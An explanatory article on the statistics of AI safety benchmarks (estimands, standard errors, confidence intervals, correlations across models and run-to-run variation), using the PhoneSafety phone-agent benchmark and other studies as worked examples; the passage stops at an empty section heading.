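# Error bars and correlation tests in AI safety benchmarks with fixed test sets

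## What a benchmark percentage and a correlation across models measure

A safety benchmark is a standard test for comparing how AI models behave in situations where they could do harm. Most use a fixed test set, which is a published, unchanging list of test cases on which every model gets a score. Researchers usually run a handful of models on the list and publish a percentage for each. They often add a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that summarises how closely the models' scores on one measure follow their scores on another. Researchers disagree about how much uncertainty there is in these numbers, and much of the disagreement arises because they don't state what a given number estimates.

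### From test cases to a percentage

A test case gives the model a choice, such as whether to comply with a harmful request in a chat window. For an AI agent (a model that operates software for a user), the choice might be whether to approve a payment on a phone when the user never authorised it. A person, a fixed rule or another AI model then labels the reply or action, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers divide the number of outputs with each label by the number of cases. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports 424 safe actions by one phone-use agent in 684 cases, a rate of 62.0%.

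The arithmetic behind a benchmark percentage is exact, but the result is uncertain because a model may act differently when given the same case again. Language models normally pick each piece of their output by a weighted random draw, so an agent that declines a payment in one run may approve it in the next with nothing changed. For any one case, a model therefore has some probability of acting unsafely, and a single run shows only one outcome.

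### Three rates behind one percentage

Suppose a test set has ten cases and we know the model's probability of an unsafe action in each. In practice, no one knows these probabilities, so the ones in the table are invented. The table also gives the outcomes of two runs, with U for an unsafe action and S for a safe one.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
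| Probability of unsafe action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Run 1 | S | S | S | S | S | S | U | U | U | U |
| Run 2 | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | U | U |

The *observed rate* is the percentage of cases with a given outcome in the recorded run or runs. Here it is 40% in run 1 and 20% in run 2.

The *fixed-set rate* is the average of the model's probabilities over the cases in the test set. The ten probabilities add up to 3, so the fixed-set rate is 30%, though neither run gave a result of 30%. If the model always did the same thing on the same case, every probability would be 0 or 1, and one run would give the fixed-set rate exactly.

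The *population rate* is the average probability over the wider population of cases that the test set stands for. If the ten cases are payment screens, that population might be all the payment screens an agent could meet on users' phones. Suppose the model's average probability of an unsafe action is 22% across that population but 30% on the ten test screens, because those ten happen to be rather hard. A thousand more runs on the same ten screens would bring the measured average very close to 30%, but estimating the population rate more accurately would require testing other screens.

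Statisticians use the word *estimand* for the quantity that a reported number is supposed to measure or estimate. A "40% unsafe" in a results table could have any of the three rates as its estimand, and the table seldom makes clear which. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two estimands. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on one fixed benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. These are the fixed-set rate and the population rate, with correct answers in place of unsafe actions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the guidance, evaluators often publish a single accuracy figure that could refer to either. The summary lets evaluators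 choose the estimand and recommends only that they define it explicitly.

Treating the test cases as draws from a larger population is an assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states it openly and describes the larger population, usually called a *superpopulation*, as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. This population is easy to picture for some test sets, such as the payment screens. It is harder to picture when a benchmark's authors wrote the cases one by one to cover a list of hazards, because no random draw took place.

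### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, defined as the standard deviation the estimate would show over many repetitions of the procedure that produced it. What counts as a repetition depends on the estimand, so the same percentage from the same run can have two correct standard errors. If the estimand is the fixed-set rate, a repetition means running the same ten cases again. A case with probability p contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and these variances sum to 0.80 across the ten cases, so the standard error of a one-run rate is √0.80 / 10, or about 8.9 percentage points. If the estimand is the population rate, a repetition means drawing ten new cases and running them, and the standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 10), or about 13.1 points.

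Evaluators don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate the standard error from the data. For independent cases with yes-or-no outcomes, and with the population rate as the estimand, Miller gives

SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

where s̄ is the observed rate and n the number of cases. With 60 unsafe actions in 200 cases, s̄ is 0.30 and the standard error is about 3.2 points. A standard error covers chance error only. If the scorer wrongly marks every polite refusal as unsafe, the rate will be wrong by the same amount in every repetition and the standard error will give no sign of it.

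A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many valid uses, produces ranges containing the true value of the estimand 95% of the time. For large samples, the standard interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example of 200 cases, this gives 23.6% to 36.4%.

The 95% describes how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the population rate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings, including the belief that the rate has a 95% chance of lying between those two numbers. The true rate either lies in this particular interval or it doesn't. To assign a probability to that, an analyst would need further assumptions about which rates were plausible before the data came in. The 95% also doesn't apply to estimates from repeat studies. Greenland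 and colleagues calculate that, even under ideal conditions, a second study of the same size has only an 83% chance of producing an estimate inside the first study's interval, because the second estimate has its own random error.

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that a hypothesis and a statistical model (a full set of assumptions about how the data arose) are true. Suppose a developer states that its agent acts unsafely on 10% of payment screens. A tester draws 20 such screens at random, runs the agent once on each, and sees five unsafe actions. If the 10% figure is right and the screens are independent, the probability of five or more unsafe actions is 0.043, which is the one-sided p-value.

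The 4.3% is not the probability that the developer is right, because the calculation assumed from the start that the 10% figure was true. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a set of principles from the American Statistical Association, rules out this reading and also rules out reading the p-value as the probability that chance alone produced the data. Nor does a p-value measure the size of an effect, because a trivial difference can have a tiny p-value in a huge test and a large difference can have a high one in a small test. A p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05 does not show that there is no effect, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better.

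Greenland and colleagues point out that a small p-value counts against a test's assumptions taken together, without showing which one is wrong. In the payment example, the 10% figure might be wrong, but the screens might also have been near-copies of one another, or the tester might have run several such checks and published the one that looked bad.

Professionals get these definitions wrong about as often as students do. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 80% of methodology instructors endorsed at least one of six false statements about a significant result. In another, with more than 500 Dutch students and researchers, about 2% recognised that all six statements about a confidence interval were false, though other researchers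 have criticised that questionnaire. Readers may therefore misinterpret an error bar, which is the mark on a chart, or the ± in a table, that shows a standard error or confidence interval.

### Correlation across models

When a study has two scores for every model, researchers can check whether the scores are correlated across models. The set of models compared is the *panel*. Here are five invented models, each with a general capability score and a safe-action rate. Rank 1 is the highest value on each measure.

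| Model | Capability | Safe actions (%) | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 62 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 40 | 47 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

*Pearson's correlation*, r, measures how close the points come to a straight line. With x and y for the two scores and x̄ and ȳ for their averages over the panel,

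r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

A model raises r if it is above average on both scores or below average on both, and lowers r if it is above average on one and below on the other. For the five models, r = 1,020 / √(1,480 × 904), or 0.88.

*Spearman's correlation*, ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to the ranks, so only the order of the models matters. When no two models tie, it reduces to

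ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of models and dᵢ the difference between model i's two ranks. The squared differences in the table add up to 4. With n = 5 the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If models do tie, the analyst gives each the average of the ranks they share and goes back to Pearson's formula.

*Kendall's correlation*, τ, works through the panel pair by pair. A pair is concordant if the model with the higher capability score also has the higher safety score, and discordant if the order flips. Without ties,

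τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

Five models make ten pairs. Only A–B and C–D are discordant, which gives τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

The same table gives r = 0.88, ρ = 0.8 and τ = 0.6, so comparing a Pearson coefficient in one study with a Kendall coefficient in another is a mistake. The coefficients also respond differently to changes in the scores. If model E had scored 5 on both measures, the ranks would be the same and so would ρ and τ, but r would rise to 0.95 because of that one very weak model. None of the three depends on how safe the models are overall. Subtracting 20 points from every safe-action rate in the table would leave all the coefficients unchanged.

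### Describing and inferring

A *descriptive claim* is about the cases, runs and models that the researchers observed, while an *inferential claim* is about ones they did not observe. The two can be worded very similarly.

| Descriptive claim | Inferential claim | What the inference adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model A was safe in 424 of 684 cases. | Model A acts safely about 62% of the time. | Further runs, and usually further cases |
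| Model A was safe in 424 cases and model B in 405. | Model A is safer than model B. | That the lead would survive a rerun or a new set of cases |
| Across these five models, capability and safety had a Spearman correlation of 0.8. | More capable models tend to be safer. | Models outside the panel |

If the counting is right, the claims in the left-hand column are true whatever the standard error, but those in the middle column can still be false. "Model A is safer than model B" is ambiguous because an author may intend it as shorthand for the counts, while a reader choosing between the two models takes it as a forecast.

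Even published researchers find it hard to separate describing a sample from inferring something from it. Lytsy and colleagues describe two experiments in which McShane and colleagues showed published researchers summaries of a study and varied only the p-value. The researchers drew different conclusions about the same data depending on whether the p-value was above or below the significance threshold, even when the question explicitly asked them to describe the sample and not to infer anything from it.

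### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether an exact rate needs an error bar. Tang and colleagues call their percentages exact measurements on a fixed set of cases, so they omit per-model error bars. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, wants a standard error next to every score because he treats the questions only as a sample of the underlying skill. A middle position is to report a rate for the published cases alone but still account for variation from one run to the next.

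The other dispute is over what a correlation across a few models can show. Some authors use the coefficient only to describe the models they tested. Others add a p-value, either from a textbook formula or from a permutation test, which compares the observed correlation with those obtained by reshuffling one of the two lists of scores. A p-value suggests that the result applies beyond the tested models. But researchers rarely choose models at random. They use what is available, often several models from the same few developers, and it is not obvious what larger population five or eight such models could represent.

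## The case for reporting exact rates without error bars

Tang and colleagues deliberately left error bars out of the main results for their benchmark, PhoneSafety, and explained why in an appendix. PhoneSafety is a good test of the argument because they also publish the counts behind every rate.

### PhoneSafety's design and rates

To build the benchmark, Tang and colleagues had people carry out planned tasks on real Android phones and recorded about 75,000 steps in more than 130 Chinese apps. They then looked for moments when the agent's next action decides whether the interaction stays safe. In one example, the user has asked for a song and the screen shows a subscription page that requires payment first. Stopping to ask the user is safe, but tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. The main screening covered 14,684 steps and flagged 885 candidates. After human review and a further round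 aimed at under-represented situations, the team had 736 valid cases and chose 700 to give the benchmark a fixed size and broad coverage.

The agent should refuse a harmful instruction in 195 of the 700 cases and check with the user before acting in 221. Another 170 test whether it stops before doing more than the user authorised. The rest are 78 deceptive screens and 36 requests for unnecessary permissions.

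The model under test gets the user's instruction, the recent actions and the current screen, and proposes one next action. Scoring software compares the proposal with two reference actions, one safe and one unsafe. A proposal that matches neither goes into a third category, "failing to do anything useful". An agent that taps a blank part of the subscription page spends no money, but the tap isn't evidence of caution, so Tang and colleagues don't count it as safe. Their main analysis drops 16 cases that the software can't score, which leaves 684.

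| Model | Ordinary phone tasks (%) | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 424 (62.0%) | 71 (10.4%) | 189 (27.6%) | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 405 (59.2%) | 97 (14.2%) | 182 (26.6%) | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 396 (57.9%) | 54 (7.9%) | 234 (34.2%) | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 109 (15.9%) | 238 (34.8%) | 337 (49.3%) | 31.4 |
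| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 255 (37.3%) | 168 (24.6%) | 261 (38.2%) | 60.3 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 119 (17.4%) | 195 (28.5%) | 370 (54.1%) | 37.9 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 72 (10.5%) | 284 (41.5%) | 328 (48.0%) | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 130 (19.0%) | 65 (9.5%) | 489 (71.5%) | 66.7 |

The first column of figures comes from a separate set of 7,168 ordinary phone steps. The last column, which Tang and colleagues call conditional safety, leaves out the cases where the model did nothing useful. This third category matters because a model can have a low unsafe rate while often doing nothing useful. AutoGLM 9B, for example, took an unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases but did nothing useful in 71.5%.

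Tang and colleagues state neither the number of runs nor the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The results do contain one recorded outcome per model per case, since every row of counts adds up to 684 and the eight "nothing useful" counts add up to the 2,390 that Tang and colleagues report elsewhere.

In the appendix on statistical reporting, the authors call their percentages "exact corpus-level measurements on fixed evaluation sets" and contrast them with estimates from repeated randomised training runs. They therefore emphasise exact rates and omit error bars for each model. They also treat the correlations across the eight models as descriptive. They say their main conclusions rest on patterns shared by several analyses rather than on small gaps between neighbouring models.

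The paper doesn't object to intervals in general. To check the labels, two experts independently judged a sample of the models' outputs and agreed on 86.1% of the 158 representative ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.781, with a 95% interval of 0.685 to 0.866. Reporting this interval is consistent with the appendix, because the experts saw only a sample of the outputs, whereas every model faced all 684 cases.

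The contrast with training runs is less helpful, because retraining Gemini would produce a different model and few readers would take 62.0% to describe that one. Readers are more likely to wonder what the same model would do if someone ran the same 684 cases again, which the appendix doesn't discuss.

### A complete count has no sampling error

Suppose a tester can't run all N cases in a test set, so she draws k of them at random, without repeats, and uses their average to estimate the average over all N. How far off will her estimate typically be?

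Let yᵢ be 1 if the recorded action on case i was safe and 0 if it wasn't. Let Ȳ be the average over all N cases, and dᵢ = yᵢ − Ȳ. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the draw includes case i and 0 otherwise. The error of her estimate is

error = (1/k) Σ Iᵢdᵢ

Each case has a k/N chance of selection, so Iᵢ has variance v = (k/N)(1 − k/N). The draws aren't independent, because a case that takes one of the k places leaves fewer for the others. For two different cases the covariance is −v/(N − 1). The deviations dᵢ add up to zero, so the products dᵢdⱼ over all pairs of different cases add up to −Σdᵢ². Putting these together,

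Var(error) = (v/k²) × Σdᵢ² × (1 + 1/(N − 1)) = (σ²/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1)

where σ² = Σdᵢ²/N is the variance of the scores across the test set. Taking the square root gives

SE = (σ/√k) × √( (N − k)/(N − 1) )

The first part is the standard error for a random sample, and the second is the *finite population correction*. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a study of how to reduce benchmarks to smaller subsets, uses the same result but includes the 1/√k factor in the correction.

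For Gemini 3.1 Pro's safe actions, σ is 0.485 and N is 684.

| Cases drawn (k) | SE without correction (points) | Correction | SE with correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.92 | 4.5 |
| 342 | 2.6 | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| 600 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 684 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

The count includes all 684 cases, so there is no sampling error and the standard error is zero. An evaluator who reports 62.0% ± 1.9 is using the formula for a sample from an infinite population. The rate in that population may be worth estimating, but Tang and colleagues don't present their percentages as estimates of it.

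The derivation treats each yᵢ as a fixed number. *Random Is Almost Enough?* states explicitly that the scores are non-random and that all the randomness comes from the choice of subset. If the model itself behaves randomly, the zero applies only to the observed rate. In the previous section's ten-case example, two complete counts gave 40% and 20%. *CleanScore* (2026), which describes a method for checking whether models do better on published questions than on fresh versions of them, likewise notes that auditing every item removes the uncertainty from item sampling but may leave randomness in the model's output.

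A complete count can still be wrong if some items are misclassified. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of cybersecurity disclosure in Chile, handles this well. It claims no sampling error for proportions of its full catalogue of 915 entities, but it lists the ways its detection rule could misclassify an entity. It reserves confidence intervals for figures generalised from a smaller sample. The rates in PhoneSafety are likewise exact only with respect to the scoring software's labels.

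### Greedy decoding and run-to-run variation

Some benchmark authors argue that run-to-run variation is absent as well. Evaluators set the temperature to 0 to get *greedy decoding*, in which the software always takes the option with the highest weight instead of drawing at random. If the same input then always gives the same output, a single run gives the exact fixed-set rate.

*MermaidSeqBench* (Shbita, Ahmed and DeLuca, 2025) makes this argument for a benchmark of 132 written descriptions that models have to turn into diagrams. It reports no error bars because greedy decoding "eliminates run-to-run variance". As a robustness check, two AI judges scored the diagrams. The judges agreed on the broad trends, but their scores for the same model differed by up to 36 percentage points on individual criteria.

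In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to a test of questions about hospital discharge summaries. Fifteen of the models they tested ran at temperature 0, which they say gives "deterministic outputs for which error bars do not apply". Seven others ran at a higher temperature or at a default setting that the researchers couldn't change. Every model ran only once, but they also consider the benchmark large enough to make the accuracy figures stable, since it has 8,036 questions about the content of the summaries, each paired with one about the evidence.

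The second reason is reasonable. If a model's answer to each of the 8,036 content questions were a coin toss, the worst case for stability, the run-to-run standard error would be about 0.6 points, assuming independent answers. The answers aren't quite independent, because the questions come in 967 conversations and a mistake in one turn can cause others. If all the answers in a conversation were right or wrong together, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, which implies that the error bars would be short but doesn't show that they don't apply.

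*HiddenPathQA* (2026), a test of question answering over databases of linked facts, is more cautious. It omits error bars because the benchmark is fixed and most of its experiments use "deterministic or near-deterministic decoding", but it calls the omission a limitation and provides scripts so that others can do repeated runs.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of compressed models using software tools, found that greedy decoding (temperature 0) was reproducible for most tasks but not all. Even perfect reproducibility would make the rate exact only for the fixed test set. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) treats greedy decoding as deterministic but still gives confidence intervals, because the number of test questions is finite. It calculates them by recomputing the score on many random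 resamples of the questions. The intervals are about ±6 points for test sets of around 240 questions and ±3 or less for sets of more than 1,200. This is consistent with Shbita and colleagues, because a deterministic model can have an exact rate on a fixed test set and an uncertain rate on the wider population of questions.

Tang and colleagues don't report a temperature for PhoneSafety, so they can't use the greedy-decoding argument. Their case for exact rates depends only on the complete count.

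### Intervals without a random sample

An interval can also mislead by suggesting that someone drew a random sample. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, criticize criminologists for putting standard errors on whatever data they could get. They argue that the usual formulas mathematically require random sampling, so a researcher who applies them to a convenience sample is making a claim about how the data arose, even if she doesn't mean to. Some researchers reply that their data are a random sample from a hypothetical population. Berk and Freedman consider this circular, because that population is defined only as the one from which the data would be a random sample, and they conclude that inferences to such an imaginary population are themselves imaginary.

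Wrongly assuming that cases are independent can make an interval much too narrow. In one simulation, a probation officer who has just issued a citation becomes more likely to cite the next person. For an investigator who sees 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula, which assumes independence, gives a standard error of 3.8 points, but the correct figure is 5.8 points.

Safety benchmarks are seldom random samples. Shbita and colleagues started with ten diagrams written by an expert, used a language model to help expand them to 40, then reached 132 by applying rules that reorder branches and rename participants. Tang and colleagues chose their 700 cases partly for coverage, so the mix of situations reflects their judgement.

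The mix of cases affects the results. Seed 2.0 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by nine safe actions overall. Claude was safe in 29 more of the 192 harmful-instruction cases in the main analysis, while Seed was safe in 36 more of the 216 cases that called for checking with the user. If the team had replaced about 30 of the checking cases with harmful instructions, and each model had kept its rate on each kind, Claude would have scored higher overall. A textbook standard error would misdescribe this uncertainty because it treats the mix as random, when the team chose it.

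*When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), an analysis of head-to-head comparisons between AI agents, makes a careful version of this case. Its results support "exact descriptions of the named panels" but not claims about future agents, because there was neither a sampling frame (a list from which agents are drawn at random) nor good reason to treat unseen agents as interchangeable with the tested ones.

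The danger of false precision is no reason to give up intervals, though. *BudgetBench* (2026), a comparison of memory methods for AI agents, warns that tight intervals from its single run of 89 items per task "would create false precision". Yet it prints exploratory intervals in an appendix and calls for a full study to report them throughout. Leaving out the interval doesn't stop readers from generalising. A bare "62.0%" also looks precise, and it gives readers no assumption to question. An evaluator who states which population an interval refers to, as Miller does, at least lets readers reject that assumption.

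### Censuses and apparent populations

Statisticians argued about complete counts long before AI benchmarks existed. *On the interpretation of censuses as samples* (Deming and Stephan, 1941) distinguishes two uses of a census. A census has to be complete when it serves as an inventory of the people living in a country on a given date. But "a census is only a sample" when it is used for scientific generalisation or for decisions, because its data describe the past and the decisions concern the future.

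Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, distinguishes two kinds of study. In an *enumerative* study, people will act on the material that the study covers. For example, the US census determines how many seats in Congress an area gets, and for that purpose only the number of people living there matters. In an *analytic* study, people will act on the process that produced the material, as when a farmer uses last year's trials to pick a variety of wheat. Deming's criterion for telling them apart is that a 100% sample completely answers the question in an enumerative study, within the limits of the method of measurement, but is "still inconclusive" in an analytic one.

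By this criterion, the same PhoneSafety table can serve either kind of study. If a contest gives its prize to the agent with the most safe actions on the 684 cases, Gemini wins and a confidence interval would be irrelevant. A phone maker choosing an agent for next year's handsets has an analytic problem, which a complete count of the 684 cases doesn't solve. Tang and colleagues have this second kind of use in mind when they hope that their evaluation may support better release decisions, though they also warn against treating the benchmark as a certificate of safe deployment.

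Deming's argument gives only limited support to people who want error bars. He held that there is "no statistical method by which to extrapolate" to other patients, other soils or longer use of a drug. A standard error from one set of conditions doesn't measure how results would change under others, and predicting that requires knowledge of the subject. He describes a railway that found, over two years of tests, little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron ore pellets per car. The finding was useful because the engineers and accountants were confident that it would hold in the following years, which statistical theory couldn't have established. For a phone agent, the corresponding worry is that apps will change their screens, which the 1.9 points in the table above don't account for.

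Deming also defended studies that use hand-picked material. Researchers use agricultural stations and hospitals because they are convenient, yet much scientific knowledge came from comparisons made there. A large difference between two treatments under any conditions shows that they really differ in some way, even if those conditions never recur. He had randomised comparisons in mind, so the parallel with benchmarks is loose, but his argument supports giving some weight to the gap between Gemini's 424 safe actions and MobileAgent's 109, whatever population the cases represent.

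Sociologists faced this problem with data sets that cover every member of a group, such as all the US states. In *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations*, Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) called such data sets "apparent populations". Nobody can collect the data a second time, so it is unclear what a standard error would mean. They suggested a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst starts with a judgement of how plausible different values are and revises it using the data. This avoids imagining repeated samples, but the result depends on the starting judgement. Bollen, Firebaugh and Rubin each published a reply, and Firebaugh's was titled *Will Bayesian Inference Help? A Skeptical View*.

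Berk and Freedman later illustrated the basic trade-off with a researcher who asks the women in one shelter for victims of abuse whether they want restraining orders. If the shelter wants to plan for its current residents, she can treat them as the whole population and has no sampling uncertainty. But she then can't generalize the percentage to future residents or other shelters.

### Which sentences the exact rates support

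This argument justifies leaving error bars off claims that only describe the recorded results, including comparisons and rankings, however small the gaps. For example, "On these 684 cases, Seed 2.0 Pro took nine more safe actions than Claude Opus 4.6" needs no error bar. But the present tense in "Gemini takes the safe action on 62% of these cases" implies that a rerun would give about the same result, even though the claim is limited to the same cases.

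Tang and colleagues make both descriptive and inferential claims.

| Statement in PhoneSafety | What it needs beyond the count |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 ranks third on ordinary phone tasks and first on conditional safety | Nothing, as a description of the recorded results |
| AutoGLM 9B took no safe action on the deceptive screens | Nothing |
| Three weaker models "often continue the harmful trajectory instead of stopping it" | Further runs, and harmful instructions outside the test set |
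| "General Capability Does Not Predict Safe Choices" | Further runs, other cases and other models |
| The rate of doing nothing useful reflects a model's capability, not its safety | Other models, and an explanation of why the failures happen |

The fourth statement is the heading for the paper's first main finding, and the conclusion repeats the finding without limiting it to the eight models. The paper's stated limitations are that it tested single decisions in Chinese apps and that its cases don't cover every setting. These limit how far the results apply, but the heading is still a general claim about capability and safety, which the defence of exact rates doesn't cover.

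The abstract makes the weaker claim that models that do better on ordinary tasks "are not always the ones that behave more safely". One solid counterexample is enough to support this, and the results include a strong one. MobileAgent 3.5 beat Kimi 2.5 on ordinary tasks, 52.8% to 48.7%, but took far fewer safe actions, 109 to Kimi's 255. Tang and colleagues, however, begin their "clearest evidence" with Claude's lead over Gemini in conditional safety, 88.0% to 85.7%. They say in their own appendix that the main conclusions don't rely on small gaps like this between neighbouring models.

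Their most general conclusion, that a system should get no credit for safety merely because no harm occurred, needs the least statistical support. Given the definitions, it follows from a single case in which an agent avoided harm by doing nothing useful, and AutoGLM 9B alone had 489 such cases.

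## Error bars for repeated runs on the same cases

A complete count has no sampling error if only the recorded outcomes matter. A middle position is that the test set is fixed but the model's behaviour can vary between runs. If someone ran the same 684 phone screens again, Gemini might take 415 or 430 safe actions instead of 424. On this view, 62.0% is an estimate of Gemini's average rate of safe actions on these screens over repeated runs, and it needs an error bar for chance in the model's behaviour but not for the choice of cases.

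### The variance of an estimated fixed-set rate

Let pᵢ be the model's probability of a safe action on case i. An evaluator runs each of N cases R times and takes the average of all NR outcomes as her estimate. A yes-or-no outcome with probability pᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the runs are independent, the variances add up, so

Var(estimate) = R × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (NR)² = w / (NR)

where w = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N is the average within-case variance. The standard error is the square root of w/(NR). A case on which the model always does the same thing adds nothing to w, while a case on which it is equally likely to go either way adds the most, 0.25/N.

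The evaluator doesn't know the pᵢ, so she has to estimate w from the share of safe outcomes on each case, p̂ᵢ. Simply putting p̂ᵢ in place of pᵢ gives too small a figure, because the average value of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) over many repetitions is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × (R − 1)/R. Multiplying by R/(R − 1) corrects this:

ŵ = (1/N) × Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × R/(R − 1)

With two runs, ŵ is half the share of cases whose outcome changed. In the ten-case example from the first section, the outcome changed on cases 7 and 8, so ŵ is 0.10, while the true value is 0.08. The two runs average 30% unsafe, with an estimated standard error of √(0.10/20), or 7.1 percentage points, compared with a true standard error of 6.3 points.

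### Why one run isn't enough

With a single run, every p̂ᵢ is 0 or 1 and the correction divides by zero. No other formula would fix this, because very different agents can produce the same record. One agent might always act safely on 424 of the screens and never on the other 260, while another might have a 62% chance of acting safely on each screen. Both could produce the 424 safe actions that Tang and colleagues recorded for Gemini.

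A single run does put a limit on the standard error. If p̄ is the fixed-set rate and b is the variance of the pᵢ from case to case, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = w + b

Since b can't be negative, w is at most p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.236 for a rate of 62.0%. The table shows three possibilities for one run of 684 cases.

| Assumption | w | Standard error (points) | Cases expected to change in a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
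| Every pᵢ is 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-case variance is a quarter of the total | 0.059 | 0.9 | 81 |
| Every pᵢ is 0.62 | 0.236 | 1.9 | 322 |

The textbook formula for independent cases also gives the 1.9 points in the last row. This is the worst case for the fixed-set rate, so an evaluator with only one run could report a standard error of "at most 1.9 points". A second run would show which row is closest, because the expected number of changed cases differs so much between rows.

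### How often safety outcomes change

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured these changes by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests, depending on the model, did not get the same label all five times. The changes were concentrated in a few topics. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies across all the temperatures shared a label. Of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were.

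Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is insufficient. This is a good argument about individual prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time, so someone looking for the particular prompts that get past a model's training should test each prompt more than once.

The case is weaker for the overall rate, because changes in individual outcomes partly cancel out. Suppose the outcome is whether the model refused. A request whose outcome changed at least once in five runs adds at most 0.3/N to ŵ, so even if 23.6% of requests changed, ŵ would be at most 0.071. The standard error of a one-run refusal rate over 876 requests would then be at most about 0.9 percentage points.

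### Zhou and colleagues' test of 16 models

The most detailed measurement of both kinds of uncertainty comes from programming. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the 100 most recent public problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. They ran each problem five times with each of two prompt versions, at temperature 0.3, and LeetCode's software accepted or rejected each program. One problem had missing responses, so they dropped it for every model, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged runs.

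Five runs of 99 problems are not 495 independent trials, because several answers to one question aren't independent draws. Miller had already warned against pooling answers for this reason. Zhou and colleagues show that the textbook interval for the pooled data is wrong for either estimand. These are the full widths of their 95% intervals for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Score (%) | Pooled runs | New problems | Same 99 problems |
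|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1 | 8.7 | 17.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

For the median model, the pooled interval is 2.05 times too narrow for a claim about new problems, because five runs of one problem give much less information than one run each of five problems. It is 1.96 times too wide for a claim about these 99 problems, because it treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation between runs. These medians exclude two models with inconsistent settings.

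Simulations confirmed both errors. Nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the rate for new problems in only 60% to 72% of simulated data sets, but contained the fixed-set rate almost every time. Intervals from the w/(NR) formula contained the fixed-set rate 91% to 94.5% of the time. Their coverage was lowest when the simulated model resembled Qwen-Turbo, whose outcomes rarely changed between runs, which left little data for estimating w.

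Zhou and colleagues also ranked the 16 models and checked whether they could distinguish each model from the next. At the 95% level, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs, including all three pairs among the top four models. The three pairs they could distinguish were fourth and fifth place, 13th and 14th, and 14th and 15th.

This count concerns new problems. For the same 99 problems, the variances that Zhou and colleagues publish imply that only about six of the 15 gaps are small enough to be due to chance, if the models' runs are independent. The leaderboard is therefore much more reliable for comparing the models on the published problems than for predicting how they would compare on others.

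### What more runs can gain

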